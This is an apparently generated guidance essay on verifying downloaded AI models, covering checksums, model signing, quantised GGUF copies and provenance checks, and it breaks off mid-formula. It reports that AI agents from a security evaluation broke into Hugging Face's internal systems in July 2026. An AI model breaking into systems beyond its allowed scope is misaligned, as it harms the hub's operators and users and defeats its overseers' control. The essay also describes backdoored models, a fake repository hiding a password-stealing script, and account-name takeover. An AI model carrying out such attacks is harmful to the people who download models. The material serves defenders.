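# Checking third-party AI models before use: guidance for end-users and deployers

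## What a third-party model consists of and what can go wrong

A third-party AI model is one that someone other than its user trained, copied, compressed or runs. Most organisations that use AI rely on such models, since few can afford to train a large one. Users of a hosted model send their text to a provider, which runs the model on its servers and returns an answer. Users of an open-weight model download its files, which the developer has made public, and run them on their own machines. The files usually come from a model hub, a website where people share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading hub, many of them made by modifying other people's models over several generations.

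A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a model in its own work or product, whether or not it hosts the model. Nobody can tell what a model will do with a given input by reading its few billion numbers, the way a programmer can read the source code of ordinary software. Deployers therefore depend on indirect evidence about the file and its makers, and on samples of the model's output.

An imaginary advice charity receives letters from clients about debt, housing and benefits, and its caseworkers would like a short summary of each letter before an appointment. The letters contain account numbers and medical details, so the charity does not want to send them to an outside company. A volunteer suggests running an open-weight model on the office computer. The developer's files are too large for that machine, but the volunteer finds a quantised copy on a hub. Quantised copies store the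 weights at lower precision, so they need less memory. Nobody at the charity has heard of the community member who made this one.

### What arrives in a download

Nearly all of a download consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, part of the manual for its Transformers software library, shows a sample index that lists about 29 gigabytes of weights in six files. The loading software also needs a configuration file, which gives the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The software builds a model to those dimensions, fills it with random numbers, then replaces these with the published weights. Two models with the same configuration can behave quite differently because their weights differ.

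The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model reads. A language model only continues a sequence of tokens and has no separate channels for the deployer's instructions, the client's letter and its own earlier answers. A small program called the chat template therefore joins them into one text, with markers that show where each part begins. Developers choose different markers, even for models built from the same base. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two such models, both built from Mistral-7B, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* explains that the template is a script in a language called Jinja2. Anyone who edits that script changes what the model reads without changing any weights, and someone using a chat window normally wouldn't see the edit.

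Some models also come with Python code, because the standard software does not support their design. Transformers runs that code only if the user switches on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Hugging Face advises extra care when doing this, and suggests loading from a fixed revision of the repository so that the code cannot change between loads.

The charity's copy would probably look simpler, because GGUF, a format that many people use to run language models on personal computers, needs only one file. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF and interaction with Transformers*, that file usually contains the configuration, the tokenizer's vocabulary and all the weights. It also holds the chat template. The format's specification, which the free operating system project Debian distributes, has fields for the model's name, its author, its organisation and the person who quantised it. Whoever makes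 the file fills in these fields as plain text, and Debian documents a standard tool that copies a GGUF file with a new name, description or chat template. The author's name inside a file is therefore weak evidence of who made the model.

Users of a hosted model receive none of these parts, only answers.

### The route to the charity's computer

A developer, often a company or a research group, trains the model and uploads the files to a hub under its own account. A community member downloads them, converts them to GGUF, quantises the weights and uploads the result under a different account. The hub stores both versions, and the volunteer picks one. Anyone along the way can alter the model or describe it wrongly, even without meaning harm.

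| Step | By carelessness | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model | Poor training data; a vague or mistaken description | A hostile developer plants a backdoor |
| The developer publishes it | The wrong version goes up | A thief takes over the account and replaces the files; an impostor opens an account with a similar name |
| A community member quantises it | The wrong starting model; a faulty chat template | Extra training before compression; an edited template; a false label |
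| The hub stores and delivers it | An incomplete or outdated file | An intruder swaps the file, and perhaps the checksum shown beside it |

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The model otherwise performs normally, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) notes in guidance now shared by seven other national agencies. A community member who compresses an altered model in good faith may well pass the alteration on. The Australian centre lists compression among the techniques that can disrupt malicious changes, but expects it to help against only some attacks and often to reduce the model's performance.

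It is hard to say how many people depend on a community member's copy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes only 4% of Hugging Face downloads to quantised models, against 21% to fine-tuned models, meaning those trained further for a narrower purpose. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), re-uploads for use on local machines are especially common for small, popular models, which are the ones an office computer can run. The same report warns against treating downloads as a measure of use, because automated systems inflate the counts, while a large installation may download a model only once.

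There is better evidence on how crowded this part of the route is. Wang and Buyya (2026), in *EvoCache*, examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face on 22 August 2026. Of the 100 most popular language models among them, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. The researchers then formed 738 groups, each with the same model at the same type of quantisation from different publishers. In 724 of these groups, or 98.1%, the publishers had no identical file in common. (They sorted the files by the original model that each publisher declared, so a false declaration would have gone into the count unnoticed.)

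The differences mostly have innocent causes. Publishers use different sample texts to decide which weights matter most, store some parts at different precision and arrange the descriptive data in a different order. Wang and Buyya examined 23 pairs of files whose makers had used different sample texts or settings. Where they could line up the weights of the two files byte by byte, a median of 81% of the bytes were the same. Any check for exact equality would fail on such a pair, however similar the files are. The volunteer therefore learns almost nothing from finding that the charity's copy differs from another publisher's copy of the same model.

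### Four questions that people run together

When the charity's manager asks whether the model is "safe" or "the real one", the volunteer could be answering any of four questions: whether the file is unchanged, where it came from, whether it is safe to load, and whether it is fit for the task. Each question needs its own evidence, because a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others.

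Suppose the volunteer computes the file's checksum, a short value that changes if anything in the file changes, and it matches the one on the community member's page. The match shows that the file has not changed since it was uploaded. But if the community member put harmful code in the file before uploading it, the checksum will still match and the file will be unsafe to load. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that checksums and signatures in general have this limit, because such a check "only verifies integrity against the source" and does not cover what happened before publication.

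Even when a file's origin is certain and nobody has deceived anyone, the downloaded file can differ from the one that was released. The charity might know the community member personally and download from the right account, but the connection could fail before the last part of the file arrives.

A file can also be safe to load but come from a different source than its label indicates. For example, a file may contain only numbers and descriptive text, and the software reading it may have no flaw that such a file could exploit, so it opens without harming the computer. But the uploader may have trained a well-known developer's model further on texts of unknown origin and given the result the original model's name. A user could not tell this from the file loading normally.

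An authentic, intact and harmless model may still be unfit for the task. It may leave the payment deadline out of its summary of a debt letter, or handle the language in which half the clients write badly. A malicious model that does the task well is worse for the charity, because it appears to be a success. It may summarise twenty trial letters well while code that ran during loading has copied the client files. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that a malicious model can run hidden code and still perform as expected, so good summaries don't show that a model is safe.

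### What official guidance asks, and of whom

The broadest official text is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), from the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published it in October 2025, and the current version dates from March 2026. According to its list of changes, the revision added advice on quarantining outside data and on testing whether a model performs as expected.

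The agencies write for organisations and staff that deploy or develop AI systems, and Australia's agency marks the page as for large organisations and government. They describe ten risks, each with a "key question" that readers can also ask a vendor. Four of the questions concern the model. One is "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?", and the other three cover malicious changes to the model, hidden malware and unusual inputs. The remaining six cover training data, software, hardware and outside service providers. The agencies let each organisation decide which measures come first.

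A volunteer can follow some of the agencies' recommendations, such as choosing a file format that cannot run code, or keeping a list of the model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. Others assume a contract with a supplier. For example, the agencies want organisations to require an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, data, software and suppliers that make up an AI system. The charity has no supplier to require one from, because it got its model from a stranger who gave the file away.

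Other official texts fit the charity no better. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, is for organisations that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially in "high-threat, high-value environments". It expressly excludes organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. The charity is therefore covered while it runs the model itself, but would not be if it used an online chatbot instead. The guidance recommends inspecting an imported model in a separate, secure environment before running it among the organisation's other systems, which suits the charity well. But it also recommends requiring two people for access to the weights, which a small office is unlikely to manage.

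The Australian Cyber Security Centre has separate advice for small organisations, written with its New Zealand counterpart and an Australian small-business council. This advice concerns cloud-based tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot (NCSC-NZ, 2026), so neither it nor the guidance for larger organisations covers a small organisation that downloads a model. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* counts employees and consumers who use a model, including an open-source one, as end-users, but it directs its expectations at developers, system operators and those who control the data.

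The closest match is a checklist, the University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely*. Oxford wrote it for people who want to use open-source models with University data or connect them to University systems, and arranged it by stage. Before the download, users check the publisher, the base model, the licence and the file format, and record the exact version. Before any test they compare checksums and scan the files. Before deployment they run structured tests and try the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Approval then depends on three questions:

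- Can the user trace where the model came from and what it was trained on?
- Has it behaved acceptably in tests that reflect real use, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave?
- Is there a named owner, a documented version and a review date on record?

A single "no" pauses the process. This is a demanding standard for the charity, because a volunteer who traces the copy back to the developer may find that the developer never disclosed the training data. The University of Oxford also tells users to download only from the original source and to avoid re-uploaded copies unless someone has validated them separately. On a strict reading, this covers the community member's file. Comparing its checksum with that of the developer's original cannot validate it, because quantising changes the weights, so the checksums would differ even if the community member had done everything right.

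## Checking that the file is the one its publisher released

The volunteer can use the community member's checksum to find out whether the file on the office computer is the one the community member uploaded. The developer's checksum is no use for checking the charity's copy.

Integrity means that a file has not changed since a stated point, such as its upload, so an incomplete download lacks integrity even if it comes from the right developer. Authenticity means that the file comes from the party whose name it carries. A perfect copy of an impostor's file has integrity but not authenticity. A checksum tests only integrity, while a digital signature can test both if the user knows whose signature to expect.

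### How a checksum detects a change

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The usual choice today is SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters (digits and the letters a to f). The function reads the file in blocks of 64 bytes and mixes each block into a running value through 64 rounds of shifting, adding and combining bits. Changing a single bit of the file therefore changes the running value at that block and at every later one, and roughly half the bits of the final value end up different. For example, the SHA-256 value of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, it begins with ef537f25.

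Different files with the same SHA-256 value must exist, because there are more possible files than values, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. Replacing a particular model with a harmful file that has the same value would take about 2^256 attempts, or more than 10^51 years at a billion billion attempts per second. A dishonest publisher has an easier task, because they can choose both files: a harmless one to show people and a harmful one to swap in later. This takes about 2^128 attempts, which at the same speed is still around ten trillion years. MD5 and SHA-1, two older hash functions, are weaker. Researchers have made pairs of different files with the same value under each, so a match on either is good evidence that the file wasn't changed by accident, but a dishonest publisher could still have planned a swap.

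### The check, step by step

1. **Find the published value.** Hugging Face shows a SHA-256 value on the page of each large file. The volunteer should also note which version of the repository the page belongs to, because publishers can change a repository at any time and each change gets its own identifier.
2. **Compute the local value.** Windows has the command `Get-FileHash`, macOS has `shasum -a 256` and most Linux systems have `sha256sum`. Each one reads the saved file and prints its value without loading the model.
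3. **Compare all 64 characters.** It is best to let the computer do this. People tend to look at the first few characters, and an attacker can make a file that agrees in the first eight after about four billion attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.
4. **Record the result.** The record should give the repository, the version identifier, the file name, the checksum, the date and the place where the volunteer found the published value.

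If the values differ, the download is usually incomplete or the file is from another version. The volunteer should download it again and not open it until the values match. When a model comes in several files, each needs this check, including the small ones, because a change to the configuration or the chat template does not alter the weight files' checksums.

The charity can use the version identifier to pin a revision, which means loading one exact version of the repository instead of "latest". Software that loads "latest" fetches whatever the publisher uploaded most recently, so the charity could test one model in March and run another in April. Pinning prevents this, but it doesn't help if the pinned version was bad from the start.

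### Where the published value comes from

An intruder who can replace a file on a hub can probably replace the checksum beside it. If the hub calculates the checksum from the stored file, it will display the new file's checksum automatically, and the volunteer's check will succeed.

An independent channel is a source for the published checksum that the same intruder is unlikely to control, such as the developer's own website or a colleague who downloaded the file a month earlier. To avoid detection, the intruder would have to make the same change in both places. A blog post is not an independent channel if its author copied the checksum from the hub after the intruder swapped the file.

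| Source of the published value | What a mismatch can reveal | What a match can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same hub page as the file | A damaged or incomplete download | An intruder who replaced the file and the value |
| The developer's own website | Also a swap on the hub | An intruder in both places; harm done before publication |
| The user's record of an earlier download | Any change since that download | Anything already wrong with the earlier file |

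This check is harder for the charity, because its community member may have no public presence outside the hub. The volunteer could ask that member for the value, or look for someone who downloaded the same file some time ago.

No channel helps with harm done to a model before it is published. The national cyber agencies point out in their joint guidance that checksums and signatures both have this limit.

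### How model signing works

A user who relies on checksums alone needs a trustworthy checksum for every file in every release. Signatures reduce this work because the user only has to learn once how to recognise the publisher. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. The publisher then uses the private key to sign a particular piece of data. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key.

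The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source security. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model and lists the hashes. It then signs the list and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model unchanged. The list can cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer together.

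To verify a model, the software checks the signature on the list of file hashes, computes the hashes of the local files and compares them with the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says the signature is valid only if all the parts match. Signing each file separately would be less safe. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then combine correctly signed files from different versions, and the parts might not work together. A list also saves time with very large models, because the software can compute many hashes at once.

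Private keys are a burden because anyone who steals one can sign anything in the publisher's name. The specification accepts several kinds of keys and certificates, but the signing tool defaults to Sigstore, a public service that avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to the signature and is valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

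The log also lets a company look for signatures in its name that it didn't authorise, such as one made by a rogue employee. Google, whose engineers helped build the signing tool, says the log makes it impossible to show different versions of a signed model to different users. But the log doesn't stop anyone from signing a bad model, and an unauthorised signature may go unnoticed if the company never checks the log.

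A user who wants to verify a model signed in this way runs a command of this form:

```
model_signing verify MODEL_FOLDER --signature SIGNATURE_FILE
  --identity SIGNER --identity_provider LOGIN_SERVICE
```

The user has to supply the last two values: the signer's identity, which may be an e-mail address, and the login service that confirms it, such as GitHub. The software can't fill these in, because anybody with a suitable account can produce a valid signature for any model. In Red Hat's tutorial, for example, the reader downloads an IBM model from Hugging Face, signs it with their own login and verifies it under the same identity. The check succeeds, although the reader had no part in making the model. When the reader then deletes the configuration file and runs the check again, it fails, even though the weights haven't changed.

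So users who check signatures also need to get the signer's identity through an independent channel. This is easier than finding such a channel for every checksum, because a publisher can use the same identity for all its releases.

The timing of signing and verification also matters. CoSAI recommends that publishers sign a model as early as possible, since an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends that users verify the model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it. For the charity, the second check would make sense if the file had spent some weeks on a shared office drive.

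### How many models carry a signature

Since March 2025, the chip maker NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue, NGC. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that signed models have a "Signed" badge, and gives instructions for checking the signature independently. Its example is Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. Users check signatures in the catalogue against NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check establishes that NVIDIA released the files, but not that Meta signed them.

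NVIDIA's instructions have a weak point, at least for new users, because they tell the user to fetch the certificate from the catalogue's server. Anyone who took control of the catalogue could in principle provide an altered model with a new signature and a matching certificate. A user who had already saved the original certificate would notice the difference. NVIDIA also sensibly advises users to check the hash of the verification tool, since a fake tool could report success for any file.

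OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for signing models on Kaggle, a model hub owned by Google. Authors upload models as usual, and the hub automatically signs them under the author's Kaggle account, checks the signature and displays the result. Signing therefore takes authors almost no effort, which probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the cryptography. But the signature only shows which account uploaded the model. Someone who takes over the account can also get valid signatures, and users still need to know which account really belongs to the publisher, such as Meta.

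Hugging Face matters most to the charity, but its support for signing is the least clear. Sigstore designed its software so that Hugging Face could build it in. In April 2025 Red Hat still described this as a future possibility, and in July OpenSSF named only NGC and Kaggle as examples of hubs with signing. Publishers can put a signature file next to a model on any hub, but users then have to find it and run the check themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions in passing that NVIDIA has since bought Hugging Face. It is uncertain whether Hugging Face will adopt NVIDIA's signing practice.

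Nobody appears to have measured what share of popular models a user can verify under the OpenSSF specification. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites the closest figures, from a 2023 study. That study reported that signing was about as common on Hugging Face as in two large collections of software packages, where 0.1% and 0.5% of packages had signed releases in their linked code repositories. The share may well have risen since, because the study came out two years before the specification, but a volunteer who picks a popular model on Hugging Face today can't count on finding a signature.

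### Correct checks on the wrong file

A harmful model can have a valid signature, because the developer may have meant harm or an intruder may have altered the model on the developer's computers before it was signed. Google says that its approach works "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". CoSAI adds that signing doesn't in itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

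CoSAI recommends reading every signature as a claim by its signer. The basic claim is that a model has a particular hash, "as attested by identity A". Users first decide whether they trust A, then check the signature. If a claim by A turns out to be false, they can trust A less in future. This is useful for a company with many suppliers and the staff to keep track of them. The charity may download only one model a year, so it would learn little from experience and would depend on A's reputation with others.

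A checksum also doesn't show who made the file. An impostor can publish the correct checksum of a malicious file. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a fake copy of an OpenAI repository topped Hugging Face's trending list in 2026, and its creators could have published correct checksums for its files. A signature would expose such an impostor only if the user checked it against OpenAI's real signing identity. If the user copied the identity from the impostor's page, the check would succeed.

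### The charity's quantised copy

The copy's hash can't match the original's, so the only exact way to test whether the community member worked honestly is to repeat the quantisation and see if it produces the same file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether an outsider could do this for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weight file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything an outsider would need.

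Four things determine the weights in the finished file:

- the full-precision weights that the maker started from
- the recipe, which sets the precision for each part of the model
- the calibration data, statistics about which weights matter most
- the software environment, including the program's version, the compiler that built it and the type of processor

The first and third were available for 148 of the 198 repositories. This count is generous because it includes further-trained models for which the parent model's weights were available. It falls to 111 if the repository itself must contain a full-precision file. None of the 198 repositories fully described the environment. GGUF has no field for it, and although 19 publishers' pages named the version of the quantising program, none gave the compiler or processor type.

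The type of processor can affect the quantised file because of differences in rounding. The program divides the weights into small blocks and stores each block as a set of coarse codes, plus a scale by which to multiply them. For most popular types of quantisation, it searches for the scale that best reproduces the original weights. Some builds of the program multiply and add in a single step and round once, while others round after each operation. When two scales are almost equally good, the difference in rounding can change which one the program picks, and therefore which codes it stores.

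Liu and Tsai ran the same version of llama.cpp, a widely used program for making and running GGUF files, on an Apple computer and a Linux computer. Repeated runs on the same machine always gave the same file, but the two machines gave different files for three of the four types of quantisation. When they switched off the combined step, the two machines gave identical files for all four types. Switching it off made no measurable difference to quality in the one model they tested for this.

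They also tried to rebuild eight published files from four repositories by one publisher, which had disclosed the program's version, the full-precision weights and the calibration data. Using only the information on the publisher's pages, they reproduced one file. After they added the exact recipe, which they read from the published files, and the right compiler setting, seven of the eight had weights identical to the published ones on a standard PC processor. The eighth came from an older version of the program, and they never found the environment that had produced it.

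So exact rebuilding is possible, and publishers could make it much easier by recording a few more details. It is still a job for specialists, and it has limits:

- The calibration data has to come from the publisher. When Liu and Tsai recalculated it from the same sample text, none of the 186 sets of values was identical, and the resulting file differed in 141 of its 335 parts.
- They compared only the weights and left out the descriptive part of the file, where the chat template is. A match of this kind wouldn't reveal an edited template.
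- A faithful copy of a malicious original is still malicious, and some originals may misbehave only after quantisation.

A file that nearly matches the publisher's release may still have been tampered with. Liu and Tsai found that random changes to as many as about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among the ordinary differences between legitimate copies. Their statistical test also missed a small, targeted change.

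The community member could sign the copy, and CoSAI wants anyone who quantises a model to do this. The charity would then know that later versions came from the same person. But someone who had tampered with the model could also sign it, and the developer's signature covers only the original. Liu and Tsai therefore conclude that signing a copy proves where it came from, but not that it is faithful to the original.

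The charity can avoid most of this by making its own copy. Quantising with llama.cpp runs on the computer's main processor, so the volunteer wouldn't need specialised hardware. They could borrow a computer with enough memory and disk space, download the developer's files, check them against the developer's checksums or signature, and quantise them there. The charity would still depend on the developer and llama.cpp, but not on a stranger. However, nobody else would have tried this copy, so the volunteer would have to find any mistakes in it. Some developers publish their own quantised versions, which are the simplest choice where they exist.

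### A break-in at the hub

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI later said that the agents came from one of its own security evaluations. Because Hugging Face stores models and displays their checksums, users had reason to ask whether any of the models had changed.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). This is a weaker claim than the company makes about its own software packages and container images, which it "verified clean", because a search can miss evidence that exists. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) and Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* repeat the finding about models but attribute it to the company, so they don't confirm it independently.

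Hugging Face published a longer technical account on 27 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents had gained write access to some systems. But the company, with support from outside forensic specialists, found that no unauthorised software change had reached users and that the machines it examined had written nothing to its database. This suggests that the agents did not alter hosted models, but the evidence comes mainly from the company that was broken into, and the database finding covers only the machines it examined.

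The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Users who had recorded a model's checksum and revision before 11 July could check the model for themselves by downloading the same revision again and comparing checksums. A match would show that the new download was identical to the old one. Users who first downloaded the model after the intrusion had no such record and would have to rely on Hugging Face's findings, unless the publisher had signed the model or posted a checksum elsewhere.

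CoSAI claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk that a compromised hub alters a model. That is true if the publisher signs with an identity that the hub doesn't control and the user learned that identity from a source other than the hub. The Kaggle prototype doesn't meet the first condition, because the hub vouches for the identity of the person who uploads the model. An intruder with enough control over such a hub might be able to sign an altered model in another person's name. The signature would still appear in the public log, but the real publisher would have to be monitoring the log to notice it.

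## Finding out who made a model and what it was built from

A valid signature gives users a name, but they still have to find out who uses that name and what they did to the model. A model's provenance is who published it, which earlier models it descends from, and what data its makers trained it on. Users can often find out who published a model in a few minutes with a web browser. Testing which models it descends from takes computing power and some skill. Users nearly always have to take the maker's word about the training data.

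### Who is behind the account

The best sign of a publisher's identity is a link from the maker's own website to the account on the hub, because an impostor would have to break into the website to fake it. A link from the hub account to the website proves almost nothing, since anyone can put a famous company's address on their own hub page. The University of Oxford tells users to compare the website with the hosting account, and it makes sense to start at the website and follow its link to the account.

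Oxford also tells users to look for verified status on the hub. A badge is useful if the hub checked the organisation's identity before awarding it, but a tick can mean something else. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes a green tick that Google's Vertex AI service displayed beside some Hugging Face models to show that Google had checked they would run on the service. Some models still had the tick after their owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts.

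An account's history takes longer to fake. Oxford suggests looking at the publisher's earlier models, the record of changes to their files, and any trace of the person outside the hub. It also advises extra care when an account suddenly becomes active after a long silence, because someone may have taken it over. For the charity's community member, who may have no website, history is probably the best evidence. Two years of conversions that other people have used and discussed would make a one-off impostor unlikely, but wouldn't rule out a patient attacker or someone who had stolen the account.

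Downloads and likes are the weakest sign, because anyone with a script and a supply of accounts can produce them.

### The fake privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text. The charity might well have wanted to use it to strip account numbers from clients' letters. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the genuine model was in OpenAI's own account, `openai`. Somebody then published a repository with the same model name under an account called `Open-OSS`.

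The security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in this repository on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed the repository. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the impostors had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. Their instructions differed from the original only in telling users to download the repository and run a script.

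The script, `loader.py`, began with decoy code that printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. It then called a function whose name suggested a checksum test, but which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command led to a program that collected saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and selected files, took screenshots, and sent everything to the attackers. On macOS and Linux, the hidden step failed without any message.

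Because the command was stored outside the repository, the attackers could change what it did without editing any files on Hugging Face. A volunteer who had pinned the revision and compared every checksum would have found nothing wrong.

The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns: 504 had a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. The download count is therefore not a reliable measure of how many people ran the script.

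Anyone who started from OpenAI's website would have reached the `openai` account instead of the fake one. A user already on the fake page could have compared its instructions with the genuine ones and noticed the extra script, or opened the list of likes and noticed the names. Reading the model card carefully would not have helped, because nearly all of it was OpenAI's own text.

The same method is harder to spot when the attackers don't impersonate a well-known company. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded on 24 April by an account called `anthfu`. Five of the six had "GGUF" in their names, so they resembled the community conversions the charity is considering. The volunteer could not have checked `anthfu` against an official website, because community members often don't have one. The script would have been the best warning. A GGUF model normally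 needs one file and runs in software the user already has, so a Python script beside it has no obvious purpose.

HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran files from these repositories on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised. It recommends disconnecting the computer, wiping it and reinstalling the system, and using a different device to change every password that was stored on it.

Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes impostor organisations on Hugging Face whose names resemble or exactly match those of known companies. It traces the tactic to earlier use in the public package collections for Python and JavaScript.

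### When a trusted name changes hands

A careful user who chooses the right account can still receive a stranger's model later. Software usually fetches a Hugging Face model by a two-part name, the account followed by the model. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register its name. Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, call this model namespace reuse.

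If the owner deletes the account without moving the models, downloads stop working and users will probably notice. A transfer is more dangerous. Suppose the charity's community member moves all their models to a new account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the charity's software keeps working and nobody changes the name in its settings. An attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model under the same title. The redirect stops, and the charity's next download comes from the attacker.

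Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two large commercial services. In Vertex AI's catalogue, they found models whose owners had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to them. When Vertex AI ran the model, they gained access to the isolated environment it ran in. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They removed the code after each demonstration. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could have claimed, sometimes in default settings that users would rarely look at.

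Google has scanned for abandoned models every day since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and no longer lets users deploy the ones it finds. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone. They recommend pinning the revision, so that the download fails if the name now leads to an attacker's new repository, which won't contain the old version. They also recommend keeping a private copy of a model after checking it. The charity already has a copy if it runs the model from a file on its own computer, so it is mainly at risk when it replaces the computer or looks for an update.

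### Model cards and the AI bill of materials

Publishers describe a model's history mainly in the model card, which normally covers the intended use, base model, training and known limitations. Oxford tells users to read the card in full, treat a vague or missing one as a warning, and follow its links to papers that explain the method. The privacy-filter case shows that a good card is only weak evidence that a publisher is trustworthy, because anyone can easily copy one.

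An AI bill of materials presents much of the same information in a structured list that software can read. In 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of cyber agencies from the seven countries, published a list of "minimum elements" for such documents. The agencies sort about fifty fields into seven groups, covering the document itself, the whole AI system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Each model has 13 fields and each dataset has 10. The table below adds a column, not provided by the agencies, on how an outsider could check each entry.

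| Fields | What the supplier enters | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, identifier, version, timestamp | Which model this is and when it last changed | Compare with the hub page and the pinned revision |
| Model producer | The companies behind the original and any later training | Follow links from their websites |
| Model description | Abilities, limitations and lineage, including any earlier model behind this one | Test the lineage, with specialist help |
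| Model hash value, hash algorithm | A checksum and the function that produced it | Compute the checksum again |
| Model properties, input-output properties | Design, size, the types of input and output, and how much text the model can handle at once | Compare with the configuration file |
| Model training properties | Types of training and the stages of fine-tuning | Very little |
| Model licence, external references | Terms of use; links to papers and documentation | Read them |
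| Dataset name, description, content, identifier, hash | Which data the makers used, for what purpose and in which format | Inspect the dataset if it is public |
| Dataset provenance | Sources, collection methods, cleaning and labelling; how the makers produced any synthetic data | Very little |
| Dataset statistical properties, sensitivity | Summary statistics; whether there is personal, copyrighted or confidential material | Inspect the dataset if it is public |
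| Dataset dependency relationship, licence | Software used to prepare the data, any dataset it came from, and terms of use | Read the terms; trace any public parent dataset |

The agencies state that the elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements or standards. The document's author should enter "unknown" if the producer gives no version number, or if the author can't compute a checksum because they have no access to the model file. The author may be a different organisation from the model's producer, so users should check who wrote the document as well as who made the model.

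Most entries in a bill of materials are claims by the supplier, and a signature doesn't make them true. The agencies say that a bill of materials is not enough to secure a supply chain, and that organisations need to connect it to tools that track known vulnerabilities.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) are more critical in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology. They argue that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum, and that fields such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. They would rather start with a smaller set of fields that suppliers can already provide, and expand it later.

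There is little evidence on how complete these documents are in practice. Friedman and Leiserson describe practical use as "nascent". Several companies sell tools that produce AI bills of materials, and the memo mentions more than one major contractor that claims to use them internally. But internal documents don't help someone who downloads a free model. Given the gaps that Liu and Tsai found in popular GGUF repositories, the charity shouldn't expect its file to come with a full history.

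### Testing whether one model descends from another

A user who doubts a claimed lineage can test it. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a model tends to keep many of its parent's habits. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use this to test descent from the models' answers alone:

1. Choose random, short openings of text with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues with "be".
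2. Give the same openings to the suspect model, the supposed parent and several control models, which are similar in purpose but certainly not the parent.
3. Count how often the suspect's next token matches the parent's, and how often it matches each control's.
4. Accept the claim only if the suspect agrees with the parent more often than with every control, by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 520 of 1,000 openings and with the closest control on 410. The researchers use a standard test for comparing two proportions, which divides the difference between them by the difference that chance typically produces:

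z = (0.52 − 0.41) / √(2 × 0.465 × 0.535 / 1,000) ≈ 4.9

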